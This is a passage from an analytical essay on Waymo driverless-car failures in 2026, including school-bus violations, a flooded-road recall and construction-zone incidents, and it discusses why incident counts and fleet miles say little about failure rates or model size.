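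A software change introduced this failure, and the size of the fleet determined how soon anyone noticed it. The release reached most cars in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that the cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week, 12 citations in seven weeks is about one per 1,200 encounters. The true failure rate was presumably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. But at the citation rate, a test with 50 school bus encounters would have had about a 4% chance of showing the problem.

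Counting incidents doesn't reveal their cause, either. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing its fix, and that NHTSA is now examining whether the fix was adequate. At least one of the later cases involved human error. In January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

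Waymo's recall over flooded roads looks more like a case of exposure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, the company's cars might slow down for deep water but not stop. The recall covers systems dating from March 2022, but the event that prompted it happened on 20 April 2026, so the weakness had apparently existed for four years before a car encountered a flood that revealed it. Waymo changed its software and service areas during that time, though, so the report can't show that the failure rate per flooded road stayed the same.

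Miles are also not independent trials. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on motorway construction zones, describes five Waymo cars that drove past closure signs in Phoenix on one day in April and seven that entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. A fleet can therefore go millions of miles without a failure and then have several at once, which could easily look like a threshold.

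None of these reports gives how many parameters Waymo's networks have or how much data they were trained on. The August release may have contained a larger prediction network, a smaller one, or the same one with different training, so the school-bus failure is no evidence for or against an effect of model size. Waymo could test for such an effect by replaying its recorded school-bus encounters to prediction networks of several sizes, all trained on the same data, and counting how often each would have led the car to drive on.
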